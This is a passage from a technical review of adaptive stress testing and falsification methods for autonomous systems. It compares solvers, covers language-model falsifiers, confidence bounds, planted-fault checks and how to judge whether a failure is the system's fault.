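For smaller budgets, the method keeps several surrogates and learns only how much weight to give each. It also weights the tests to correct for its biased sampling. If the model flags 1 per cent of natural starts and ε is 0.05, a test from the flagged region gets a weight of about 0.01 and a test from outside it gets a weight of 20. This prevents the flagged region from dominating the training, but it makes small samples noisy, because one failure outside the region counts about 1,900 times as much as one inside.

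After 10,000 tests, the weighted mixture scored 0.54 on the navigation game, compared with 0.21 for the retrained single model. However, one of the mixture's three surrogates had trained on the controller under test. The experiment therefore shows that the method can pick out the right model when the mixture already contains it, but not how well a mixture would adapt to an unfamiliar system.

Yang and colleagues' main comparison of failure rates is between their method and random testing. They cite the 2018 conference paper on AST for self-driving cars as related work but do not run its solver. Their method draws its starts from the natural distribution, so likelier failures turn up more often among the starts it flags, but it does not search for the likeliest failure.

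### Starting from the hardest conditions

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* starts with human judgement about what makes a task hard. An engineer names the hardest value of each starting variable, such as the highest speed, and the method tests near those values first while spreading its tests over the whole range. Despite its name, the method doesn't build on earlier failures.

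The method spreads tests out by looking for the largest gap. Suppose a variable runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test goes close to 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, and the one after goes close to 0.5. With several variables, the method chooses a value for one at a time, starting with the variable that has the largest gap. It tests the ends of the range first because the gaps there count in full. If the hardest value lies in the middle, a simple mapping swaps the middle and the ends.

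The method needs no model, no reward and no readings, only a simulator that accepts a starting state and reports a failure. The experiment used four controllers that failed in between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests, and *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives the average number of tests to the first failure over 20 repeats:

| Task | Starting variables | Hardest first | Random testing |
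|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 63 | 492 |
| Landing on the moon | 2 | 70 | 533 |
| Driving up a hill | 2 | 444 | 2,177 |
| Walking humanoid robot | 47 | 525 | 1,261 |

A wrong guess makes the method slower. On the hill, the engineer guessed that the car would struggle most from a standstill at the bottom, but the failures were some way up the slope. MDPFuzz, which follows the controller's reward, needed only 96 tests there. The method's advantage also shrinks when there are many variables. For the humanoid, the difference from CureFuzz could have been due to chance.

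In AST, this method is best used to choose starting states, and an ordinary solver can then search from each one. Using it to choose the disturbances makes less sense, because it tries extreme values first and those are the least likely. The hardest starting states also need a check that a good controller could survive them, because hitting a pedestrian who starts a metre in front of a fast car is not evidence of a fault in the driving software. The researchers made this check for their tasks.

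Other searches do reuse earlier results. In *DiCriTest*, Chu, Yue and colleagues (2025) store past scenarios and make small changes to those where the controller's behaviour is most sensitive. When this stops producing enough failures, the search moves to regions it has hardly tested. They report finding an average of 56 per cent more critical scenarios than competing methods across five controllers.

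The switch is there because a search that only learns from known failures tends to find similar ones. For example, in the pole-balancing experiment, a method called quality-diversity search found many failures by repeatedly changing the ones it already had. But it missed a separate group of failures in which the cart started near one end of its range with almost no speed, and more tests would have been unlikely to find them.

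### Language models as falsifiers

A language model can use general knowledge of cars, pedestrians or aircraft to propose disturbances. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) give the model the safety requirement in temporal logic, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten attempts. For each attempt, they include the robustness, the moment that determined it, and some output values. The model proposes one new input, the simulator runs it, and the loop repeats until the system breaks the requirement.

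In their running example, a car must stay at or below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. The input consists of ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake. The model predicted from the input names alone that full throttle with no braking would give the highest speed, and the car exceeded the limit in the first simulation.

This method needs no replay, because each attempt runs from the beginning. It only partly helps an engineer who has no measure of distance to failure, because the robustness value it uses is such a measure. Only the first proposal can be made without it.

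Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested the method on 21 requirements from a yearly competition for failure-finding tools, with ten runs each. With gpt-5-mini, the small OpenAI model they mainly used, the method ranked first or tied for first on 14. The table shows two of its successes and two of its failures, with the number of successful runs and the average number of simulations in those runs.

| Requirement | Language model | Best competition tool | Random sampling |
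|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (AT1) | 10 runs, 1.0 | 10 runs, 4.8 | 0 runs |
| Chasing cars (CCx) | 10 runs, 9.0 | 10 runs, 110.5 | 7 runs, 338.1 |
| Gear changes (AT51) | 0 runs | 10 runs, 8.7 | 1 run, 923.0 |
| Neural network controller (NN) | 1 run, 97.0 | 10 runs, 2.0 | 10 runs, 38.6 |

The language model had a budget of only 100 simulations per run, compared with 1,500 for the other tools. That may explain why it never matched random sampling's single success on the gear requirement. It doesn't explain the model's poor results on the neural network controller, where random sampling would succeed within 100 simulations about 93 per cent of the time. The method does badly when the input names suggest no strategy or when the robustness is flat. On the gear requirement, the robustness stays at fixed levels because gears change in whole steps.

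Another test measured how much the names matter by giving a smaller model only numbered inputs and robustness values. The model needed 25.2 simulations on average to find a violation of the speed limit, and one run in ten failed. When the prompt also included the names and the requirement, the average fell to 1.4 and no runs failed. But not every quick success comes from understanding the system. On one requirement (NNx), the smaller model succeeded at its first attempt in all ten runs even without names, while random sampling never succeeded. Its first guess was probably a round number or the end of a range, which any numerical search could also try first. The benchmarks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

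The competition included ForeSee, which uses Monte Carlo tree search. However, its tree represents parts of the safety requirement rather than sequences of disturbances, so ForeSee's results don't provide a comparison with an AST solver.

A method that needs fewer simulations can still take longer. On the car requirements, each attempt with gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds. For one requirement, AT6a, it needed 3.3 attempts on average, while the best competing tool needed 7.4. If we ignore the competing tool's own computing time, the language model is faster only when a simulation takes more than about 66 seconds. A 50-step rollout at the speed of NVIDIA's DriveSim takes about seven minutes, so the method could save time there.

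The search minimises robustness and ignores likelihood, so it settled on full throttle for the whole run, the most extreme input available. An engineer could add the log-likelihood of each attempt to the prompt and, after the first failure, ask for more likely failures. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues didn't try this. Their speed example also has only ten numbers to choose, compared with 300 in a crosswalk rollout. Asking the model for a few named quantities, such as when the pedestrian steps out and how fast, would keep the task closer to the kind it handled well.

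## Comparing simulation cost and failure likelihood

Most of the evidence on which solver to use comes from two crosswalk experiments, one from 2018 and one from 2020. In both, some solvers had more information or larger batches than others, so the algorithms were not the only difference. Researchers outside AST have made broader comparisons, with many repeated runs and random search as a baseline. Those searches looked for any failure, so the comparisons help judge simulation cost but not failure likelihood.

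### Tree search against policy gradients, 2018

Koren and colleagues ran tree search and a policy-gradient solver on three versions of the crosswalk, using the same reward for both. One pedestrian starts 2 metres from the centre of the car's lane in scenario 1 and 4 metres away in scenario 2. Scenario 3 has one pedestrian at 2 metres and another who starts 5 metres away on the opposite side and walks towards the first.

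| Scenario | Tree search, steps | Policy gradients, steps | Tree search, reward | Tree search, reward without sensor noise | Policy gradients, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491 million | 800,000 | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| 2 | 1.85 million | 800,000 | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Policy gradients found the collision with the higher reward every time, but sensor noise accounts for much of the margin. Setting the noise in the tree-search result to zero shrinks the reward gap in scenario 1 from 69 to 9, assuming the car would still hit the pedestrian with perfect sensors. In that scenario, both solvers found a collision in which the pedestrian walks into the road and turns towards the car. The tree-search pedestrian almost stops and then turns sharply, while the policy-gradient pedestrian follows a smoother path, but an engineer would learn much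 the same from either collision. In scenario 3, the gap is still 52 without the noise, partly because one seed controlled both pedestrians.

The step counts are harder to compare. Koren and colleagues ran tree search 100 times, averaged the number of steps before the first collision, and multiplied the average by 100 to represent the cost of a trustworthy result. They describe no such multiplication for policy gradients. Undoing it gives the cost of one average tree search:

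| Scenario | One tree search, steps | Policy gradients, steps | Policy gradients relative to one tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.91 million | 800,000 | 16 per cent |
| 2 | 18,500 | 800,000 | 43 times as many |
| 3 | 16.1 million | 1 million | 6 per cent |

Their paper claims that policy gradients needed less than 1 per cent of the steps that tree search did. With the multiplied counts, this is true of scenarios 1 and 3, but policy gradients needed 43 per cent as many steps in scenario 2. With the single-run counts, the claim is not true of any scenario.

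Multiplying tree search's step count by 100 would make sense if an engineer ran it 100 times and kept the best collision. But a policy-gradient solver can also settle on a local optimum, so it would need repeated runs too. In scenario 2, 100 policy-gradient runs would take 80 million steps, compared with 1.85 million for 100 tree searches.

The comparison also favours tree search because the two methods' steps are counted differently. The tree-search count stops at the first collision, whereas the policy-gradient count seems to cover a whole training run. The policy-gradient counts of 800,000 and 1 million are exactly 200 and 250 batches of 4,000 steps, which would be unlikely if they marked first collisions. The policy-gradient solver probably found its first collision earlier, but the paper doesn't give that number.

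The tree search setting of 2,000 iterations probably applies to each disturbance in turn, with the solver fixing one before searching for the next. If 2,000 were the limit for the whole run, the search would stop after 200,000 steps, at 100 steps per iteration. That is about 4 per cent of the 4.91 million steps that the average run took in scenario 1.

Scenario 2 needed hardly any search. According to Koren and colleagues, the average disturbance should be enough to cause a collision from that starting point. One simulation with every disturbance at its expected value would then find the most likely failure in at most 100 steps, with the maximum reward of zero. The policy-gradient solver came close to that result after 800,000 steps. That one simulation is worth running before any solver.

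The solvers' inputs also differed, since only the policy network received the simulator's state. The 2019 experiment on starting states suggests that this mattered little. Tree search's reliance on random seeds probably mattered more, so its lower reward may be partly due to the interface to the simulator rather than the search method.

These differences amount to months of run time in a detailed simulator. At 8.9 seconds per step, as in the DriveSim run, 18,500 steps take about two days, 800,000 take 82 days, and 4.91 million take more than 16 months. Neither solver was compared with a random baseline in 2018, so it is unclear how much time either would save over random search.

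### Removing the heuristic, 2020

Koren and Kochenderfer added Go-Explore to the comparison and set up three scenarios of increasing difficulty. This time, all the solvers treated the simulator as a black box.

| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty | On | Off | Off |
| Pedestrian's distance from lane centre | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Horizon | 50 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
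| Time step | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.05 s |

Each solver ran for 100 iterations with a batch size of 500. The results appear as curves of the best reward so far, and they give this ranking:

| Solver | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradients | Likeliest failure | No failure | No failure |
| Tree search | Second | Likeliest failure | No failure |
| Go-Explore | Third | Second | Only solver to find a failure |

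In the easy scenario, all three solvers found a failure quickly. Tree search and Go-Explore then improved little, while policy gradients kept improving until the end. Go-Explore's failures in the hard scenario were about as good as those in the medium one once Koren and Kochenderfer allowed for the doubled number of steps.

They conclude that policy gradients depend on a heuristic. However, the medium scenario removes the distance penalty and also moves the pedestrian 2 metres further away, where the average disturbance no longer causes a collision. Either change could have stopped the solver. Two more runs would have separated the effects, one from 4 metres without the penalty and one from 6 metres with it. The 2019 experiment provides partial evidence. Recurrent networks with the distance penalty found collisions in 30 of 32 bins, half of which had the pedestrian starting 5 metres away,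 so the greater distance alone probably did not stop the solver. In the highway experiment by Feng and colleagues, PPO learned nothing from a crash-only reward, which also suggests that the missing penalty mattered.

The search may also have been too short. Koren and Kochenderfer don't specify whether the batch size of 500 counts steps or rollouts. If it counts steps, each policy update used only ten rollouts and the whole search took 50,000 steps, so finding no failure in 100 iterations is a weak result. The 2018 solver used 800,000 steps even with a heuristic, and its designers found that batches smaller than 4,000 made training too noisy. If the batch size counts rollouts, the search took up to 2.5 million steps in the medium scenario, and the result is much stronger.

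The easy scenario closely resembles scenario 2 from 2018, where policy gradients reached −1.7 under the older reward, −log(1 + M). That total corresponds to between −1.7 and −4.5 under the 2020 reward, −M, depending on how the disturbances are spread over the steps. In 2020, the policy-gradient solver finished well below zero. It had no access to the simulator's state this time, but it may also have had far less training.

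Tree search also had an unhelpful exploration constant. It was set to 100, while each rollout that didn't end in failure received a penalty of at least 100,000. The constant has almost no effect next to penalties that large, so the solver would keep returning to the first branch that produced a failure. This could explain why tree search improved so little after finding its first failure in the easy scenario.

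Only the time step and the horizon changed between the medium and hard scenarios, so this is the better-controlled comparison. But if the batch size is measured in steps, doubling the horizon also halved the number of rollouts, from 1,000 to 500. The shorter time step also weakened the effect of random disturbances on the pedestrian. If each disturbance had lasted two steps, tree search might have succeeded in the hard scenario too.

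Koren and Kochenderfer don't mention repeating their runs. If tree search and Go-Explore each had a 50% chance of finding a failure in the hard scenario, there would be a 25% chance that a single run of each would show Go-Explore succeeding and tree search failing. Running each solver ten times would test whether the difference is real.

### The missing control for the backward algorithm

Koren and Kochenderfer then ran the backward algorithm on every failure the solvers had found, and all of them became more likely. In the easy scenario, the failures from tree search and policy gradients ended very close to the maximum of zero. In the medium scenario, tree search followed by the backward algorithm gave the best result.

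The backward algorithm's batches were ten times as large as the first solver's, so each two-stage method used eleven times the nominal budget of the first solver alone. The obvious control is to run the first solver alone with the whole budget, for instance for 1,100 iterations at the original batch size.

This control matters most for policy gradients, which were still improving when training stopped. In 2018, longer training alone may have been enough to bring them close to zero from a similar start. Tree search and Go-Explore had already levelled off, so more iterations would probably have helped them less, and the backward algorithm is the more convincing explanation of their gains.

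A larger budget also didn't make up for an unlikely starting failure. In the easy scenario, Go-Explore followed by the backward algorithm ended with a less likely failure than policy gradients alone. In the medium scenario, the more likely of the two starting failures led to the more likely final failure. If several failures are available, it makes sense to start from the most likely few.

### Independent tests of reinforcement learning

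Haq and colleagues reported in 2023 that MORLOT, a reinforcement learning method for testing self-driving software, found more violations than random search. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with twice as many runs. The experiment tested TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car in the CARLA simulator. At each step, the solver chose one of 17 small changes to the vehicle in front, a pedestrian or the weather. Each method ran 20 times on each of three routes, for four hours per run.

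| Route | MORLOT, violations per run | Random, with collision sensors | Random, with distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

MORLOT's advantage disappeared once both methods detected collisions in the same way. By default, the original software counted a collision for the random baseline only if the calculated distance between two objects reached zero. The distance often stayed slightly above zero in collisions that the simulator's sensors registered, so these collisions counted for MORLOT but not for the random baseline. The same mistake can occur in any AST comparison where two solvers use separate code to check for E.

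Giamattei and colleagues also found why MORLOT had learned so little. MORLOT kept a table of how good each action was in each state, but it described a state by the exact values of 19 variables. Almost every state was new, so it could rarely use what it had learned. The very narrow bins in the AST Toolbox's Go-Explore code create the same problem.

They then replaced the table with a neural network, using an algorithm called DQN, and searched only for collisions with the vehicle in front. DQN found about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight and right-turn routes. On the straight route, it also found its first collision an hour earlier on average. But for the first 50 minutes of each run it did no better than random search, because it was still choosing many of its actions at random. A solver like this needs to run long enough to get past its exploration period.

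On the left-turn route, DQN did significantly worse than random search because of its reward heuristic. The reward at each step was one divided by the distance between the two vehicles, with a bonus of a million for a collision. The solver learned to steer the front vehicle back towards the tested car, which steadily reduced the distance but made collisions rarer. Random search did well on this route partly by accident. Its steering commands mostly cancelled out, so the front vehicle drove straight into an obstacle and blocked the lane.

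These experiments support the view that a learned policy can beat random search when distance is a useful guide to failure and do worse otherwise. They don't show whether the extra collisions were likely, because the reward had no likelihood term.

### Random search against falsification tools

The 21 requirements in the language-model experiment came from the yearly ARCH competition, whose tools search for any violation of a safety requirement. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) includes uniform random sampling as a baseline, and none of the tools is an AST solver.

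Random sampling was often good enough. The competition tested it on 17 of the 21 requirements, and it found a violation in all ten runs on 12 of the 17. (Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list it as failing on the other four, including NNx, but Khandait and colleagues state that they did not test it there. The language model's quick success on NNx is therefore no evidence that it beats random sampling.)

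FReaK, the strongest tool, fits a simple model to the simulations so far, calculates which input should come closest to a violation, and tries that input. On 11 of those 12 requirements, it needed between about a third and a fortieth as many simulations as random sampling. On the twelfth (CC5), which concerns a line of cars following one another, random sampling needed 28.5 simulations on average and FReaK needed 48.2. No tool in the competition had a lower average than random sampling on CC5, although FReaK's median was lower, at 10 against 14.

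ATheNA is closer to AST with a heuristic. Its developers study each system and write a score by hand to guide the search, which they combine with robustness. On 11 of the 12 requirements where random sampling always succeeded, ATheNA needed more simulations than random sampling. It did better on some of the harder requirements:

| Requirement | Random sampling | ATheNA |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing cars (CC2) | 10 runs, 15.4 simulations | 10 runs, 127.1 simulations |
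| Chasing cars (CCx) | 7 runs, 338.1 simulations | 10 runs, 146.0 simulations |
| Gear changes (AT51) | 1 run, 923.0 simulations | 4 runs, 340.2 simulations |
| Gear changes (AT54) | 3 runs, 932.0 simulations | no successful run |

The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten and the average number of simulations in those runs. A hand-written score can slow down a search that would succeed anyway, and it doesn't reliably make a difficult search succeed. This is a good reason to run the pilot with random rollouts before writing a heuristic.

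*Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) shows a similar pattern when it compares random testing with WOGAN, a generator that learns during testing which inputs come close to a violation. WOGAN mostly did at least as well as random testing. It did significantly better on four benchmarks and significantly worse on one requirement for a fuel controller. The paper attributes good results to accurate predictions for the tests closest to failure.

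Simulation counts also leave out some of the work. The FlexiFal team chose the size of its initial dataset by trial and error, and the competition's counts don't include those trials. ATheNA's developers had to reverse-engineer each system to write its scores by hand. Corso and colleagues note that the winner of the 2019 competition needed only one simulation on some problems, but that this was "after training". They recommend comparing running times as well, which would require common hardware because participants run the tools on their own machines. AST papers have the same problem when they leave out the work of tuning a reward or running a preliminary search. Anyone choosing one of these tools can check a later edition of the competition, *ARCH-COMP 2026* (2026).

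### When the best search changes with the controller

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu et al., 2022) tested four search algorithms on nine industrial control systems. Most of the systems had both a conventional controller and several neural network controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Each search had 30 trials of up to 300 simulations to reduce robustness below zero. The table gives the number of successful trials for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, and for a fuel controller.

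| System and controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, neural (TD3) | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, neural (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the conventional fuel controller with a neural one reversed the ranking of the algorithms. Simulated annealing and SOAR were the only algorithms to find violations with the conventional controller, but both failed in all 30 trials with the neural one. Nelder–Mead found a violation with the neural controller in every trial, after fewer than seven simulations on average. An algorithm that fails in all 30 trials probably has a true success rate below 10 per cent, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

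In the nine-system benchmark, each of the four algorithms missed failures in at least one system where another algorithm found them. So when one search finds no failures, that is only weak evidence of safety. Song and colleagues present the result as proof of the "no free lunch" theorem, but that theorem is about the average over all possible search problems, and an experiment on nine systems can't prove it. After an engineer updates the driving software, the solver that worked on the old version may not work on the new one.

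### Choosing a first solver

If random rollouts already fail often, the engineer can skip the search for a first failure and improve a recorded one instead. Otherwise, the choice of solver depends mainly on whether the distance to failure is informative, how many separate decisions a rollout contains, and whether the simulator can replay a rollout exactly. If it can, the backward algorithm is a sensible second stage after any of these solvers.

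The budgets below are rough. The direct searches in the fidelity study needed about 45,000 steps to find a first failure in three of its four cases, and the 2018 policy-gradient runs took about a million steps to refine one. If the first solver finds nothing after half the budget, the results of Song and colleagues support giving the other half to a different solver.

| Useful distance to failure? | Horizon | Exact replay? | Budget | First choice | Does the choice rest on one scenario? |
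|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50 to 100 steps | Not needed | 50,000 steps for a first failure, about a million to refine it | Policy gradients | **Yes**, the crosswalk; DQN gives indirect support on two of three driving routes |
| Yes | About 50 steps | Yes | Too few detailed steps for direct search, but a cheap simulator is available | Search the cheap simulator, then use the backward algorithm | **Yes**, four variants of the crosswalk |
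| Yes, and the simulator accepts only random seeds | 12 to 50 steps | Yes | A few thousand rollouts | Tree search | No, aircraft encounters and flight planning, mainly against random sampling |
| No | About 50 steps | Yes | At least 100 iterations | Tree search | **Yes**, the crosswalk from one starting state |
| No | About 100 steps | Yes | At least 100 iterations | Go-Explore | **Yes**, the crosswalk from one starting state |
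| No | Any | No | Thousands of rollouts or more | A novelty reward, if the simulator reveals its state | No, several simulated tasks, but without an AST solver for comparison |
| Yes, as robustness | Inputs reducible to a few dozen numbers | Not needed | Up to 1,500 rollouts | A tool that learns a model of the system, such as FReaK | No, several systems, but the search ignores likelihood |

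## Judging a finished search

If a search uses up its budget without finding a failure, the engineer has to decide whether the system is safe or the solver was too weak. If it finds a failure, the engineer has to decide whether the failure is real, how likely it is and whether the system is to blame.

### When random rollouts find nothing

If a system fails in a share p of rollouts, the probability that n independent random rollouts all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

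$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If n independent rollouts produce no failures, 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. For 3,000 clean rollouts, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. Showing that a car crashes less often than the one in the highway simulation by Feng and colleagues would take about 19 million clean rollouts.

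In their survey, Corso and colleagues instead give Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid but much looser for rare failures. With 3,000 clean rollouts it gives a limit of about 2.5 per cent, and a limit of 0.1 per cent requires 1.8 million.

The 3/n limit holds only if every rollout draws its disturbances from the probability model and tests the same version of the software. After a repair, the count of rollouts restarts at zero. The limit also does not cover hazards that the model leaves out.

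### When an adaptive search finds nothing

The limit doesn't apply to a solver's own rollouts, because the solver chooses its disturbances based on earlier results. A policy that has settled on making the pedestrian walk at a steady pace can produce 100,000 nearly identical rollouts, which test the car about as thoroughly as one. If a pilot of 10,000 random rollouts found no failures and a million adaptive rollouts then find none, the limit is still 3 in 10,000.

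In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to these searches concentrating their tests in promising places, which is also what makes them fast. Their method divides the input space into regions and fits a statistical model of robustness in each. It stops dividing a region once the model confidently predicts that the region is safe or failing. The method estimates the probability that failures exist and the share of the input space they fill.

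That estimate depends on the fitted models, and it gives a share of the input space, not a probability under the disturbance model. The method also works best on inputs with few numbers. Halving the range of each of the 300 numbers in a crosswalk rollout even once would create about 2 × 10^90 regions, so an engineer would first have to describe the pedestrian with a handful of quantities.

Software testers face the same question with *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks when it is safe to stop a fuzzer that has found no bugs. *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating the probability that the next input will reveal new behaviour. One estimate, the Good-Turing estimate, divides the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 40 kinds of traffic situation appeared only once in 10,000 random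 rollouts, the next rollout has about a 0.4 per cent chance of producing a new kind.

Corso and colleagues describe a related rule that stops testing when new tests hardly increase coverage of the state space. Both measures can be misleading in an adaptive search because they fall whether the search has explored everything it can reach or the solver has collapsed and keeps repeating itself.

### Testing the solver on known answers

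If an adaptive search finds no failures, that result is only as convincing as the solver is reliable. The engineer can test the solver on problems with known answers, using the same kind of reward and the same budget as in the real search.

One way to judge a finished search is to plant a fault and see whether the solver finds it. In the crosswalk scenario, the engineer could make the driver model ignore the pedestrian for half a second whenever the measured position jumps by more than a set amount. Random rollouts should seldom trigger the fault, or finding it proves little. If a solver finds ten out of ten planted faults, its true detection rate is at least 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it finds three out of three, the lower bound is only 37 per cent. These figures apply to faults like the planted ones, so it helps to plant faults in different components, although they will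 still represent only the faults that somebody thought of.

Another test is to move the starting state until failures are easy to find, then move it back in small steps, running the solver several times at each. Suppose it finds a failure in ten runs out of ten, then seven, two and none. The gradual decline suggests that the search is getting too hard for the solver, so the first start with no failures found is poor evidence of safety. Random rollouts are a better guide than distance to which starts are easy. In the 2018 crosswalk experiment, a pedestrian 4 metres from the centre of the lane was easier to hit than one 2 metres away, because walking at an ordinary pace from 4 metres was enough to cause a collision.

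That 4-metre start is also useful because its best possible score is known to be zero. Without knowing this, nobody could tell how far short tree search's score of −38 fell.

For a small enough scenario, *dynamic programming* can calculate the best score exactly by working backwards from the horizon. Let V_t(s) be the best total log-probability of reaching a failure from state s at step t. Then

$$V_t(s) = \max_x \big[\log p(x \mid s) + V_{t+1}(s')\big],$$

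where s′ is the state that follows disturbance x. V is zero in E and minus infinity for any other state at the horizon. On a 10 by 10 grid, one car and one pedestrian have 10,000 combinations of positions. With five possible moves and 50 steps, the whole calculation takes 2.5 million evaluations. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) uses dynamic programming to estimate the probability of failure, which requires an average over disturbances in place of the maximum. Corso's 2021 thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, also tries out its methods on simple grids. A grid will expose a wrong sign or a broken solver, but success there doesn't mean that the solver can handle 300 continuous numbers.

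### How many random seeds

Reinforcement learning can give very different results when only the random seed changes. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, trained every baseline algorithm with 20 seeds to measure this. The 95 per cent confidence interval was about ±90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first runs happened to give similar results.

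*Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning benchmarks, sets a far higher standard of at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and task when confidence intervals are calculated by resampling the runs. It bases this on how often the intervals contain the true value. That many runs is practical in the crosswalk simulator, but in DriveSim, where one search took 10 hours, 100 searches would take about six weeks.

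Both studies are about comparing average scores, but an engineer testing one system may care more about how often a single run succeeds. A few seeds give only a rough estimate of that too. If five runs all find nothing, the solver could still have a 45 per cent chance of success per run. For individual runs, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends *tolerance intervals*, which give a range that should contain a stated share of runs. For example, the worst result of 29 runs is a level that at least 90 per cent of runs would reach, at 95 per cent confidence.

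### Replaying and improving a failure

When a solver reports a failure, the engineer should first replay it from the start and check that the system fails at the same step with the same total reward. A failure found in a simplified simulator also has to recur in the detailed one, since it may be spurious.

The next replays add small random changes to every disturbance. The likelihood of a continuous path is a density, so it doesn't measure how large the region of similar failing paths is. Suppose two failures have the same density and each depends on ten numbers. The first still occurs when each number changes by up to 0.1 standard deviations, but the second tolerates changes of only 0.01. The region around the first failure has 10^10 times the volume, so a failure like it is roughly 10^10 times as likely to happen. The share of altered replays that still fail is therefore worth recording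 alongside the likelihood.

The engineer can then test whether the likelihood can still rise, either by running the backward algorithm from the failure or by softening its disturbances step by step. A large gain means the original search stopped too early. If several quite different failures all improve to about the same likelihood, the result is probably near a maximum, though they may all have reached the same local maximum.

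The likelihood of the best failure found is only a lower bound on the likelihood of the most likely failure, because the search may have missed a more likely path. The tree-search score of −38, for example, was a correct lower bound but a poor estimate. If the disturbances are discrete, a pilot of n runs with no failures also gives an upper bound. It limits the total probability of failure to about 3/n, and no single failing path can be more probable than all failures together.

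Errors in the probability model also affect the likelihood. In some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found, a level aircraft suddenly accelerated vertically towards another just before the two passed. Lee and colleagues judged these encounters to be even rarer than the model predicted, because real pilots receive earlier traffic alerts that the simulator left out. Another encounter began from positions that aircraft might never reach in practice, and the likelihood of a path doesn't include the probability of its starting state. Someone who knows the real operation should review the most likely failures before anyone acts on their ranking.

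### Whether the system is to blame

In the 2018 experiment, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collisions in scenarios 1 and 3. Only scenario 2 indicated a defect in the car, which could not detect pedestrians at the kerb. The researchers suggested extending the car's sensing beyond the kerb.

A stronger solver would not have made the other two scenarios more useful. If the most likely collision in E is the pedestrian's fault, a perfect search returns that collision and misses a less likely one caused by the car.

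Koren and colleagues call for a formal model of blame. Without one, an engineer can still check whether the car could have stopped. At 11.17 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14.5 metres to stop. If the pedestrian turned into the lane when the car was 10 metres away, braking could not have prevented the collision, but at 25 metres a good controller would have stopped in time.

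Narrowing E to collisions that the car could have avoided can lead the solver to converge on unavoidable collisions instead. These have a distance of zero, so they receive the smallest distance-to-failure penalty of any outcome outside E. Giving them a larger fixed penalty removes this incentive. The narrower E also makes failures rarer, so the pilot needs to be repeated.

The aircraft tests of Lee and colleagues show how much judgement remains, because very different encounters count as failures under the same E. In some three-aircraft encounters, all the aircraft received an instruction to follow the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw in coordinating several aircraft pair by pair and were working on it. In another encounter, the aircraft in the middle had so little room that perhaps no system could have kept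 it safe.

### One failure and the total probability

An engineer can't tell how often a system fails from a likely failure. Suppose a drone flies for 20 steps and meets a gust at each step with independent probability 0.1. Controller A fails if it meets five or more gusts during the flight. Controller B fails only if it meets a gust at every step from 8 to 11.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
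| Probability of the most likely failing path | 0.0000021 | 0.000019 |
| Total probability of failure | 4.3 per cent | 0.01 per cent |

Choosing between two versions of a controller by their most likely failure can favour the more dangerous one. A perfect AST search would find that B's most likely failure is nine times as probable as A's. But A fails 432 times as often, because there are 15,504 ways to place five gusts in 20 steps, and paths with six or more gusts also end in failure.

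The number of failures a search finds is not a reliable measure of how much safer one system is than another. Lee and colleagues looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS, its predecessor, did not, and then the reverse. They searched 2,700 starting encounters each way and kept the ten best paths from each encounter. ACAS X alone failed in 28 paths and TCAS alone in 39, which is 39 per cent more. But the 28 paths came from 10 starting encounters and the 39 from 22, which is 120 per cent more. Simulation studies that Lee and colleagues cite put the collision risk between 20 and 119 per cent higher with TCAS than with ACAS X, depending on the data set. Both of the search's counts also favoured ACAS X, but the size of the difference depended on whether paths or starting encounters were counted.

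Estimating the total probability takes a method designed for it. *Importance sampling* applies the kind of correction that Feng and colleagues used for their crash rate. With N rollouts drawn from a distribution q that makes failures common, the estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}].$$

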